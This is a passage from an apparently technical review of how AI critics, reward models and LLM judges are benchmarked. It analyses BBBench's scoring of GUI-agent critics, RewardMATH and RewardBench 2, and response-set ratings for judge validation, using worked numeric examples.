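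Both Subscribe entries outscore both suboptimal actions, so GAIA gets 100% on the first boundary. It gets 0% on the second, because all three distractors outscore both suboptimal actions. On the third, it gets nine of the 12 pairs right, or 75%. All three distractors also outscore the Subscribe button, a serious mistake that the 100% doesn't reflect because those pairs are two grades apart and don't count.

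GPT-5 also gets 100% on the first boundary. It gets four of the six pairs right on the second (67%) and 10.5 of 12 on the third (88%), where one tie counts as half. Its NDCG is about 0.99, even though it ranks two distractors above the avatar, because both Subscribe entries come first and mistakes further down barely lower the score.

### Turning a verdict into a score

GAIA's verdicts on this screen are much better than its scores. Of the 11 candidates, it accepts only the two optimal ones, but it gives six of the rejected candidates higher scores than either of them.

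The cause is how Sun and colleagues convert a verdict into a number. A language model gives every possible next word a number called a logit. A word's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others, so raising all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. Sun and colleagues take the logit of "Correct" without comparing it with the logit of "Wrong". They then pass it through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 while preserving order.

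The published logits for "Correct" are −4.66 for the Subscribe button and −3.81 for opening an unnamed app. Suppose, for illustration, that the logits for "Wrong" are −6 and −1. If the model chooses only between "Correct" and "Wrong", it gives the Subscribe button a 79% chance of being correct and the unnamed app 6%. The published conversion turns the two logits for "Correct" into 0.009 and 0.022, which ranks the unnamed app first.

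Wang and colleagues select actions differently. Their agent carries out the accepted candidate with the highest confidence, or the first one sampled if the critic rejects them all. With these 11 candidates, it would tap Subscribe, whereas an agent that picked by raw logit would try to open an app without naming one.

The table compares three ways to rank the 11 candidates using GAIA's output.

| Ranking method | NDCG | Optimal over suboptimal | Suboptimal over distractor | Distractor over unrelated |
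|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of "Correct" | 0.51 | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Accepted actions first, then raw logit | 0.94 | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Verdict only, with ties | 0.96 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Random order | 0.66 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On this screen, putting the accepted actions first raises NDCG from 0.51 to 0.94. Ignoring the logits and ranking by the verdicts alone, with ties broken at random, raises it slightly further, to an average of 0.96.

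Sun and colleagues present GAIA's scores on this screen as direct evidence that binary training flattens the grades. The low NDCG is weak evidence for that, since most of the loss comes from the conversion. GAIA's score on suboptimal actions against distractors is still 0% when the accepted actions move to the top, but only because GAIA rejects all five actions involved and the raw logit still decides their order. GAIA's actual probabilities might order them better or worse, but readers can't check because Sun and colleagues publish only one of the two logits.

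GAIA did make a mistake on this screen by rejecting both suboptimal actions, which the annotators judged to advance the task. Its training labels probably encouraged this. Wang and colleagues counted an action as correct only if it matched the recorded one, with some allowance for nearby taps. In one case they describe, the recorded action was the phone's Back command, and tapping a Back icon on the screen counted as a mismatch even though it did the same thing. A critic trained on such labels learns to reject workable alternatives, whatever formula the training uses.

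The conversion also weakens Sun and colleagues' conclusion that binary training damaged GAIA and GUI-Critic-R1, the critic built by Wanyan and colleagues. Both critics started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and score below it on BBBench. But Sun and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a rating it wrote out as text and the two critics on a raw logit, so both the training and the scoring method differ. Recalculating the critics' scores from the difference between their two logits would help separate the effects of training and scoring.

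### Chance levels for a typical screen

Sun and colleagues give a chance level of 50% for pairs but none for NDCG. The following figures are calculated from BBBench's average mix of grades and are not published results.

On the typical screen, the 31 candidates have a total gain of 29, so each position in a random order has an average gain of 0.94. The reciprocals of the 31 divisors sum to 9.36. A random order therefore scores 0.94 × 9.36, or about 8.8, compared with 17.9 for the best possible order, which makes the chance level for the whole list 0.49. For the top eight positions, a random order scores about 3.7 out of a possible 17.6, or 0.21. For the top 16, the chance level is 0.32.

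These chance levels vary little with the mix of grades. For the full YouTube screen, which has unusually many suboptimal actions, they are 0.53 for the whole list and 0.22 for the top eight.

The whole-list figure is high because the divisors grow slowly, so an optimal action in last place still counts for a fifth of what it would in first. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that, with this kind of discount, the NDCG of any ranking method approaches 1 as the list gets longer. NDCG can still consistently give the better of two substantially different methods a higher score, but a score of 0.6 on a long list may be close to what a random ranking would get.

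### The results

The table shows the main results as percentages. The numbers after BBCritic's name are its sizes in billions of parameters.

| Critic | NDCG, top 8 | NDCG, whole list | Optimal over suboptimal | Suboptimal over distractor | Distractor over unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 84.5 | 77.4 | 59.8 | 75.0 |
| BBCritic-7B | 75.1 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 52.7 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 48.0 | 69.6 |
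| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.9 | 72.6 | 80.7 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| BBCritic-3B | 70.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 51.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 46.9 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.5 | 76.8 | 86.9 | 47.2 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.1 | 55.5 | 66.6 | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| GAIA | 46.2 | 63.5 | 77.2 | 45.7 | 55.3 |
| Chance (NDCG for a typical screen) | 21 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 6.4 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 47.6 | 37.0 |

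Most critics can tell optimal actions from suboptimal ones, and most have some ability to tell distractors from unrelated errors. Telling suboptimal actions from distractors is much harder. BBCritic scores 51% and 53% on this, GPT-5 60%, and Gemini 3 Pro 62%.

If each of BBBench's 652 suboptimal actions is treated as a single coin flip, a critic that guessed would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of trials. Both versions of BBCritic score within this range, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score clearly above it. The range is only a rough estimate, because the true margin of error depends on how unevenly the suboptimal actions are spread over the screens.

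BBCritic's perfect ordering of the 11 YouTube candidates is therefore unusual for it. Over the whole benchmark, it orders suboptimal actions and distractors correctly 51% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. Sun and colleagues say that its score distributions separate the two grades, which is hard to reconcile with that accuracy.

BBBench concludes from the YouTube screen, where GPT-5 confuses some of the grades, that stronger general models won't solve the problem and that critics need a different training objective. The full results suggest otherwise. The only critics in the table that clearly beat chance on this boundary are two strong general models with no special training as critics. The stronger model in each family also beats the weaker one by 12 points (GPT-5 over GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro over Gemini 3 Flash).

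Little of this shows up in NDCG, which scores the whole list. BBCritic-7B scores only 1.3 points below GPT-5, and GPT-4o scores 80.7% even though it gets slightly less than half of the pairs on the middle boundary right.

### Scores below chance

GUI-Critic-R1 scores below chance on every measure, although its 47.6% on the middle boundary could be bad luck. A critic with no understanding of the screen would score close to chance, so GUI-Critic-R1 must be ranking actions partly in reverse order on the other measures. Reversing its ranking would give 73% on optimal against suboptimal actions and 63% on distractors against unrelated errors, both in line with the other critics.

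That suggests a problem with how Sun and colleagues read the score. GUI-Critic-R1 writes an analysis of the screen, gives a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", and then suggests an action. The published protocol uses the logit of "Correct" but doesn't specify where in the output they read it. If they read it before the analysis, the number would mean very little because the verdict doesn't come next, and if they read it after the analysis, it would still have the same flaw as GAIA's raw logit.

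Wanyan and colleagues' own test, described earlier, is a better measure of GUI-Critic-R1's verdicts, 63% of which were correct on the web cases. The critic may still be weak at ranking. In a comparison using binary labels, Fan and colleagues had it score the actions that several policies proposed in six sets of recorded steps, and it ranked right actions above wrong ones less often than their own critic did.

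### Two odd patterns in the general models' scores

On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking, the two Gemini models have much higher NDCG scores for the top eight than for the whole list. Gemini 3 Pro scores 63% and 46%, and Gemini 3 Flash scores 43% and 13%. The scores are rescaled because chance-level NDCG differs between the top eight and the whole list. For every other critic in the table that beats chance, the two figures differ by no more than about six points. GPT-5, for example, scores 72% and 70%, and GAIA scores 32% and 29%.

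One possible explanation is that the Gemini models returned no usable score for some screens, which then counted as zero. Each such screen lowers both raw figures by a similar number of points, but the chance score is much higher for the whole list, so that figure loses more on the common scale. If this explanation is right, the table understates how well the Gemini models rank. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they treated missing scores or how they ordered tied candidates when calculating NDCG. Ties are common when a model rates 31 candidates on a short scale.

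Sun and colleagues say they asked general models for ratings from 0 to 10, but GPT-5's scores on the YouTube screen run from −0.90 to 2.90. Each score comes with a verdict. The scores are 2.90 for "Optimal Correct", between 0.20 and 0.80 for "Semantic Error", and −0.80 or −0.90 for "Unrelated". They look like the output of a formula that combines the verdict with a confidence.

If BBBench scored GPT-5 that way, the prompt probably asked GPT-5 to distinguish between categories close to BBBench's own grades, while GAIA could only output "correct" or "wrong". In that case, some of GPT-5's lead over GAIA may come from being asked a more detailed question.

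### How BBCritic learns to rank

BBCritic scores actions by comparing vectors (lists of numbers) instead of writing a verdict. It turns the instruction and screenshot into one vector and each candidate action into another. An action's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, divided by a constant called the temperature (0.02). The Subscribe button's score of 8.56 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.17.

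The design is based on the idea that an instruction and the best action for it express the same intention, so their vectors should be close. Contrastive training moves the instruction's vector towards that of the recorded action and away from those of the other actions on the same screen.

Sun and colleagues argue that contrastive training preserves differences that binary training destroys. They base this on gradients, which determine how hard each training example pushes a score up or down. In binary training, an action labelled wrong with score s receives a downward push of 1 / (1 + e^−s). The push depends only on that action's own score, not on the right action's score.

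In contrastive training, the model converts the scores of the actions on a screen into shares that add up to one, each proportional to e^s, where s is the action's score. The loss is −log of the right action's share. Training pushes each wrong action's score down in proportion to that action's share, so the pushing almost stops once the right action is well ahead and the other shares are tiny.

In an invented example, the demonstrator tapped Buy Now, so the training labels mark Add to Cart, the cart icon and Back as wrong. Their current scores are 3, 2 and −2.

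| Training | Score of Buy Now | Push on Add to Cart | Push on cart icon | Push on Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Binary | 8 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive | 4 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Contrastive | 8 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

Binary training pushes Add to Cart's score well below zero. Contrastive training lets the score stay fairly high, as long as Buy Now scores much higher. This should make a wrong label less harmful, because the critic isn't trained to score a workable action as worthless.

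The argument explains why contrastive training might do less damage, but not how a critic would learn to rank Add to Cart above the cart icon. Both methods use the same labels, which mark the two actions as equally wrong. In the example, contrastive training even pushes Add to Cart's score down harder, because that score is higher. Any correct order between the two actions must already be present in the underlying model.

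The training data may make this worse. In the first stage, each of about 191,000 screens has one recorded action and an average of 58 other elements that count as wrong. The second stage adds about 25 plausible mistakes per screen, taken from 64 samples of a policy's output. Sun and colleagues assume that any sample that differs from the recorded action wouldn't advance the task.

The second stage is meant to sharpen the boundary between suboptimal actions and distractors. But this procedure would mislabel suboptimal actions that work, which may be why BBCritic stays at chance when distinguishing them from distractors.

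Contrastive training, like the Bradley–Terry model, determines only the differences between scores, so a developer who wanted to use BBCritic as a veto would have to find a threshold separately.

### Varying the number of wrong actions

The best evidence for contrastive training is an experiment that changes only the loss. Sun and colleagues trained the 3B model on the same first-stage data with each method, using two to 16 wrong actions per screen. Each critic then chose among a policy's samples on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks. A step counted as successful if the choice matched the recorded action. The margin is the average score of correct actions minus the average score of incorrect ones.

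| Training | Wrong actions per screen | Successful steps | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2 | 54.4% | +0.24 |
| Binary | 16 | 50.8% | −0.30 |
| Contrastive | 2 | 65.6% | +0.78 |
| Contrastive | 16 | 66.4% | +0.96 |

With 16 wrong actions per screen, the binary critic gives wrong actions a higher average score than correct ones. The contrastive critic improves slightly. The loss is the likely cause of the difference, because this comparison keeps the model and data the same, unlike the one with GAIA.

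The binary version may still have been a weak baseline. With 16 wrong actions for every right one, a model can reach a very low binary loss by giving every action a low score. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training GAIA on roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong actions, but Sun and colleagues don't mention any such correction. Their review of related work also includes SigLIP, which matches images with text and learns from a separate sigmoid loss on each pair, so judging each pair on its own can work for models that compare vectors.

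The experiment also measures agreement with the recorded action, so it doesn't test whether either method recovers the four grades. A second experiment doesn't test this either. Sun and colleagues flipped a few per cent of the training labels at random, which sharply reduced the binary critic's margin but barely changed the contrastive critic's. But real labelling errors fall mostly on workable alternatives, which are the actions that matter for the middle boundary.

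Two further experiments do report scores on the boundary between suboptimal actions and distractors. BBCritic-3B scores 48.2% with a quarter of the training data and 51.2% with all of it. It scores 47.5% when the second-stage mistakes come from its own highest-scoring wrong candidates instead of a policy's samples. All three scores are within the range that guessing would produce, though Sun and colleagues read the differences as signs of a sharper boundary.

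The same experiments appear to contain a labelling error. In the main results, BBCritic-3B has an NDCG of 70.5% for the top eight and 80.6% for the whole list, but the table on the amount of training data gives 70.5% as the whole-list figure. The same error may affect the table on the source of the mistakes, where whole-list NDCG rises from 69.8% to 80.5% when a policy supplies them. If 69.8% is really a top-eight score, the comparison mixes two measures and most of the 10.7-point gain disappears. Such a large jump in NDCG is doubtful because the pairwise scores in that table move by less than four points.

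### Results for newer models

Sun and colleagues tested the closed models in January 2026, so the figures for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are several model generations old. Newer models may well score above 62%, given how much better the stronger models did on the middle boundary, but there seem to be no published BBBench scores for them.

The closest recent results come from *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests how well models judge whether a computer agent's whole run succeeded. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successful runs and accuracy on failed ones, so random guessing would score 50%. With software tools to inspect the run, GPT-5.5 reaches 80.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 76.0%. The models judged finished runs, so these scores don't show whether they can tell a slow but useful action from a distractor before the agent acts.

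How the researchers obtained a verdict mattered more than which of the top three models they used. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it judged a run directly, without tools, about 12 points lower than with them. Qwen 3.6 27B did better without tools, scoring 77.6%, against 70.4% with them. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between critics on BBBench, where Sun and colleagues used a single scoring method for each type of critic.

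## RewardBench 2: several answers per prompt, and several correct ones

The first tests of reward models for text had two answers per prompt, one chosen and one rejected. RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in June 2025, has four answers for most prompts. A small part of it has several correct answers to the same question and checks whether a reward model gives equally good answers similar scores, which BBBench doesn't do.

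### From one wrong answer to nine

Ai2's first test, *RewardBench* (2024), used pairs of answers. A reward model is correct on a case if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so random guessing would average 50%.

The maths pairs were too easy because a person had written each correct solution and GPT-4 had written each wrong one. People skip steps, so a reward model could often pick out the correct solution by its length and style, without following the mathematics. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference in style, and comparing each correct solution with only one wrong one, made the results unreliable. They also cite findings that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the source of these pairs, are wrong.

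Their replacement, RewardMATH, has one correct solution and nine wrong ones for each problem. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that 14 models generated the solutions. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions, which makes them look more like the wrong ones. A reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so the chance level is 10%.

According to *AceMath* (2024), accuracy on the old maths pairs had passed 95%, but most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH. The extra wrong solutions explain only part of that fall. If a model won 95% of its comparisons and its errors were independent, it would beat all nine wrong solutions 63% of the time (0.95^9). Its score would fall to 30% only if it won about 87% of its comparisons. So the individual comparisons probably became harder too, as we would expect if style no longer shows which solution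 is correct.

The reward models also ranked in a different order on RewardMATH. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top models on RewardBench, scored below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7b-reward did best on RewardMATH. A developer who used the RewardBench ranking to choose a reward model for maths could have picked one of the weaker ones.

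General language models used as judges did even worse. Outside the GPT-4 family, most scored close to zero, well below chance. They tended to give all ten solutions the same rating, and RewardMATH counts a tie for first place as a failure.

RewardMATH still has only one correct solution per problem. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), recommends comparing a wide range of correct answers, as well as wrong ones, from many different models.

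### How Ai2 built the new test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) extends the one-against-many format beyond maths, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are questions that people typed to a chatbot, taken from unreleased parts of the WildChat collection of conversations. The team checked that none of the prompts appeared in 20 widely used tests of language models. Earlier tests of reward models often reused prompts from those tests, so a high score could partly reflect familiarity with the questions.

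| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | Two language models |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the rule | A program |
| Maths | 183 | Right result | Wrong result | A vote among sampled answers, then people |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | Comply with it | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people |
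| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, not each answer |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect | People |

Most wrong answers in the Focus domain respond to an altered version of the user's question. One user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. One wrong answer discusses the bomb's effects on international relations, another its effects on the environment, and a third its effects on American public opinion. All three may be well written, so a reward model that scores only writing quality has no basis for scoring the correct answer higher.

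The Factuality domain of RewardBench 2 includes both natural mistakes and subtle errors that models were told to introduce. The natural mistakes were harder for reward models to detect, but using only those would have left fewer prompts, so a little over half of the prompts use deliberate errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. RewardBench 2 excludes about 30% of the cases because the two models disagreed on them.

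An answer to a prompt with an added rule has to be helpful and obey the rule. If the only answer that obeyed the rule were badly written, people could reasonably disagree about which was best. The team avoided this by taking all four answers from the same model and leaving out rules that made the answers much worse, such as one that dictated the first letter of every word.

Safety labels also depend on a view of how a chatbot should behave. In one published example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer labeled correct is a refusal. A developer who wanted a more permissive chatbot might prefer one of the answers that give instructions. Malik and colleagues left out several contested kinds of request, but a reward model can still lose marks for following a different policy.

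The answers come from 20 models, partly because reward models tend to favour text from the model they were built on. To test this, the team had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Those built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than other reward models did. A test with answers from only one family would give some reward models an unfair advantage.

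### Choosing the best of four

In every domain except Ties, a reward model passes a prompt if it scores the correct answer highest of the four. A model that guessed at random would pass 25% of prompts, compared with 50% in a paired test, which leaves more room to distinguish weak models from strong ones.

The format also checks whether a reward model can rank a correct answer above several kinds of wrong answer at once. Suppose it ranks the correct answer about the atomic bomb above the wrong answers on international relations and public opinion, but below the one on the environment. The model would pass a test that paired the correct answer with either of the first two, but it fails when all three are included. It would also fail if a chatbot sampled these four answers and used the one the model scored highest.

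More answers don't always mean more kinds of mistake, though. In one maths prompt, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is an acute scalene triangle, and the three wrong answers all describe it as obtuse. A reward model that scores one of them above the correct answer will probably do the same with the others, so this prompt is not much harder than a choice between the correct answer and one wrong one.

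Language models acting as judges can either see all four answers and pick the best, or rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues tried both methods and reported the better result, which slightly inflates the judges' scores. Judges often gave several answers the same rating. If the correct answer ties with one other for the top rating, the judge gets half a point, and if all four tie, it gets a quarter. A judge that rated every answer 7 would score 25%, whereas on RewardMATH it would score zero.

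### The scores

Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models. The table shows some of the published results from 2025, as percentages. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 65.7 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 83.4 |
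| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 78.5 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| Ai2's Llama 3.1 70B reward model | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 82.9 | 73.4 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 33.1 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 72.9 | 86.2 | 78.2 |

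Precise instructions are by far the hardest domain. Most of the leading models score between 35% and 45%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though a short program can check perfectly whether an answer follows the rules.

The top eight averages span 1.9 points. With this number of prompts, chance could move an average by about two points either way, so the test can't reliably rank those eight. The plain average also gives small domains a lot of weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads because of its score on the 160 precise-instruction prompts, but QRM-Gemma-2-27B would be about four points ahead if every prompt counted equally.

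GPT-4o scores only 56.8% on Factuality, even though the same version of the model labelled the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.3%, even though the team kept only the prompts on which Claude agreed with GPT-4o's labels. Both would score 100% if they judged the answers as they had before. Perhaps the scoring prompts led them to consider general quality instead of accuracy alone, or their verdicts vary between runs. A judge's score on this test may therefore depend on the scoring prompt as well as on what the judge knows.

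The highest average in a 2026 version of the paper is 84.1%. That is 6.9 points above the best score at publication, a bigger gain than chance would explain.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Much of the drop could come from having three wrong answers to beat instead of one, though Malik and colleagues take it as a sign that the new test is harder. One of their reward models scored 88.9% on the old test and 72.6% on the new one. If it had an 88.9% chance of beating each wrong answer, and its errors were independent, it would beat all three 70% of the time.

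The two tests also rank the team's own reward models similarly. Across 17 of them, the correlation between the scores is 0.97. Three very weak models inflate that figure, but the published scores still give a correlation of about 0.90 without them. Moving to four answers and new prompts therefore changed the ranking of these models much less than RewardMATH's new design did for maths. Scores agreed less for reward models built elsewhere, and Malik and colleagues suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original test.

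That agreement doesn't show whether either test predicts how useful a reward model will be. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores closely track results in best-of-N selection but predict results in training much less well.

### When several answers are correct

The Ties subset uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and unlimited wrong ones. A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to violet. The score depends on both requirements.

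- The order condition requires the lowest-scoring correct answer to beat the highest-scoring wrong one.
- The margin condition requires the gap between those two answers to be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

In outline, the subset's score is a weighted average:

Ties score = w × A + (1 − w) × M

Here, A is the share of prompts that meet the order condition, M is the share that meet the margin condition, and w is the weight on order. Any prompt that meets the margin condition also meets the order condition, because the gap between the correct answers can't be negative. A reward model that gets the order right but not the margin earns only the part of the score weighted by w.

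In an invented example, three reward models score five answers to the rainbow question.

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Pink (wrong) | Brown (wrong) | Gap between correct and wrong | Spread of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| F | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| G | 8.0 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

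Model E meets both conditions. Model F ranks every correct colour above the incorrect ones but fails the margin condition, because its scores for red and violet differ by five points and its scores for violet and pink differ by only one. Model G fails both conditions because it scores pink above violet.

A test based only on order couldn't distinguish model E from model F, because both rank the five answers identically. They would have the same NDCG, and both would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. In best-of-N selection, both would pick red whenever the policy sampled it.

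The difference matters in training. Suppose a policy samples red, green, violet and pink once each, and the training method compares each answer's reward with the group average, as in the method Yang and colleagues studied for phone agents.

| Reward model | Average reward | Red | Green | Violet | Pink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6.45 | +1.55 | +1.15 | +0.75 | −3.45 |
| F | 5.50 | +3.50 | +0.50 | −1.50 | −2.50 |

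Training with model E makes all three correct colours more likely and pink less likely. Training with model F strongly favours red and makes violet less likely, even though violet is also correct. Over many rounds, the policy could learn to answer "red" almost every time. For a colour question, this would only reduce variety, but for a programming problem, a similar preference among correct answers could discourage good solutions.

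Passing a Ties prompt by luck is much less likely than passing a prompt with one correct answer among four. A random order of seven correct and three wrong answers has a 1 in 120 chance of putting all the correct ones first. Prompts with many correct answers are also stricter because one low score is enough to fail either condition.

Some models score much higher or lower on Ties than their other scores would suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats GPT-4o by 4 to 21 points in each of the other five domains but scores 11 points lower on Ties. Training data can also make a large difference. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4% after training on one set of preferences, 56.0% after training on another, and 87.6% after training on both.

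The margin condition only makes sense if the correct answers are equally good. On the sweater page, critic A scored Buy Now 0.9, Add to Cart 0.6 and the cart icon 0.3. That is the right order, with a sensible preference for the quicker route. But if a test treated the two valid actions as tied, critic A would fail the margin condition, because the gap between them is 0.3, the same as the gap between Add to Cart and the cart icon. MobiBench's labels mark both actions as valid but don't show whether they are equally good, so researchers would have to separate the slow routes from the quick ones before using the labels in a test like this.

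### Degrees of wrongness

Like WebPRMBench, RewardBench 2 doesn't test how a reward model ranks the wrong answers to a prompt, although some are much worse than others. For example, one factual prompt is about the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One wrong answer is right that each Test team bats twice, but it adds a false time limit of 90 minutes per innings. Another includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six.

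RewardBench 2 also labels partly correct answers as wrong. In one prompt, the user asks about the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. A rejected answer gives a reasonable explanation but has an emoji only after its last sentence. An answer with no emoji, or one that missed a single sentence out of ten, would get the same label.

How much this matters depends on the question. If a chatbot samples four answers to the triangle question and all four are wrong, their order hardly matters, because none gives the user the right result. All four answers to the cricket question could easily be wrong too, since long answers often contain a slip, but one might have a single false detail while another has invented rules. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score gives no direct evidence about which of those two it would pick.

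## Response-set ratings: letting raters mark every reasonable judgement

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 allows several correct answers to one question, but each answer still has a single correct label. Sometimes more than one label is reasonable. Suppose raters have to decide whether the comment "Nice work, genius" under a news story is toxic. It could be praise or sarcasm, so a careful rater may find both Yes and No reasonable.

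Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement, where raters choose different ratings but each may be sure of their own. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), attributes it to instructions that are ambiguous, with too little context to show what the speaker meant, or that use a vague concept, such as "stereotype".

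Developers usually validate a language model used as a judge by collecting several human ratings for each item, combining them into one "gold" label, often by majority vote, and checking how often the judge agrees with it. BBBench's annotators settled action grades in a similar way. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) show that validating judges this way can rank a good judge below a bad one.

### Forced choice and response sets

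Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater has to pick one option. The alternative is to ask the rater to mark every option that could reasonably apply. The marked options are called a response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only Yes, only No, or both.

Guerdan and colleagues treat a forced choice as the result of two steps. The rater first works out which options are reasonable, then picks one of them. For a yes-or-no question, this gives:

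Share choosing Yes = share who find only Yes reasonable + (share who find both reasonable × chance of picking Yes when both are reasonable)

Suppose 20% of raters find only Yes reasonable, 20% find only No reasonable and 60% find both reasonable. If raters in the last group pick Yes 20% of the time, 32% of all raters choose Yes (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2). Suppose also that a judge, asked the same question many times, gives the same three response sets in the same proportions but picks Yes 80% of the time when both answers fit. The judge then chooses Yes 68% of the time (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8).

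The majority label is No for the humans and Yes for the judge, so a standard validation would count this item as an error. But the humans and the judge agree on which ratings are reasonable, and differ only in how they choose when both fit. For example, people might give a commenter the benefit of the doubt, while a cautious model might flag anything that could be offensive.

Forced choice can also make a judge look better than it is. Judge J in the table is the one just described. Judge K never finds both options reasonable, but it happens to choose Yes as often as people do.

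| Rater | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Chooses Yes when forced | Finds Yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20% | 20% | 60% | 32% | 80% |
| Judge J | 20% | 20% | 60% | 68% | 80% |
| Judge K | 32% | 68% | 0% | 32% | 32% |

A forced-choice validation would give judge K full marks, even though it finds Yes reasonable far less often than people do.

Collecting more forced-choice ratings wouldn't fix this. A thousand raters would make the 32% estimate more precise, but anywhere from 32% to 100% of them could still find Yes reasonable. The share would be 32% if everyone who chose No thought Yes was unreasonable, and 100% if they all thought both options were reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it includes a rule for what to choose when several ratings seem right. Adding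 a Maybe option for "both are reasonable" would fully specify a yes-or-no question.

### Who decides the doubtful cases

Guerdan and colleagues argue that a judge should match people's response sets so that the developer using it can decide how to treat doubtful cases. The developer sets a threshold, and an item counts as toxic if at least that share of raters find Yes reasonable. A platform for children might suppress a comment at 20%, and a political forum only at 90%.

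With a threshold of 50%, the human ratings in the example would suppress the comment, because 80% of raters find Yes reasonable. Judge J would suppress it too, but judge K would let it through. The judges disagree at any threshold above 32% and up to 80%. At 90%, neither would suppress it, so the choice of judge wouldn't matter.

This argument depends on what the developer wants to know. A platform that suppresses a comment only when most people would call it toxic needs the forced-choice ratings. Under that rule, it should keep the example comment, and judge K would give the right answer.

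### Four ways to compare a judge with people

The study's agreement measures fall into four groups, depending on how researchers combine the ratings. The last two columns show the results for the example, with a coverage threshold of 50%.

| What the measure compares | Example | Judge J | Judge K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common forced choice | Hit rate (1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch) | 0 | 1 |
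| The share choosing each option | Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where 0 is best | 0.27 | 0 |
| The judge's usual choice with the options enough people find reasonable | Coverage (1 if it is among them) | 1 | 1 |
| The share finding each option reasonable | Squared error, where 0 is best | 0 | 0.24 |

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also belong to the first group. They correct for chance agreement, but they still start from one forced choice per item.

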